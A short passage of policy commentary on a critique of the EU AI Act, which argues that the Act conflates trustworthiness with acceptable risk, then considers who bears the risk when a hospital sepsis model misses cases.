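Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) make a more basic criticism in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*. They argue that the Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. People trust or distrust an institution for many reasons, including their experience of it and whether they had any say in its decisions, and a regulator can't create that trust by declaring a risk acceptable. They also object that the Act treats trustworthiness as pass or fail, when it can vary by degree and change over time. People may therefore trust a system more than it deserves because it has passed.

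Much of this is persuasive, though the EU can reply that a regulator has to set a threshold, because a hospital either may buy a product or may not. Any sensible standard for a sepsis model also involves judging how much risk is acceptable, because no model will find every case. The harder problem is who accepts the risk. A manufacturer, an assessor and a hospital can all agree that missing 20% of cases is acceptable, but the patients in that 20% bear the harm, usually without having been asked.
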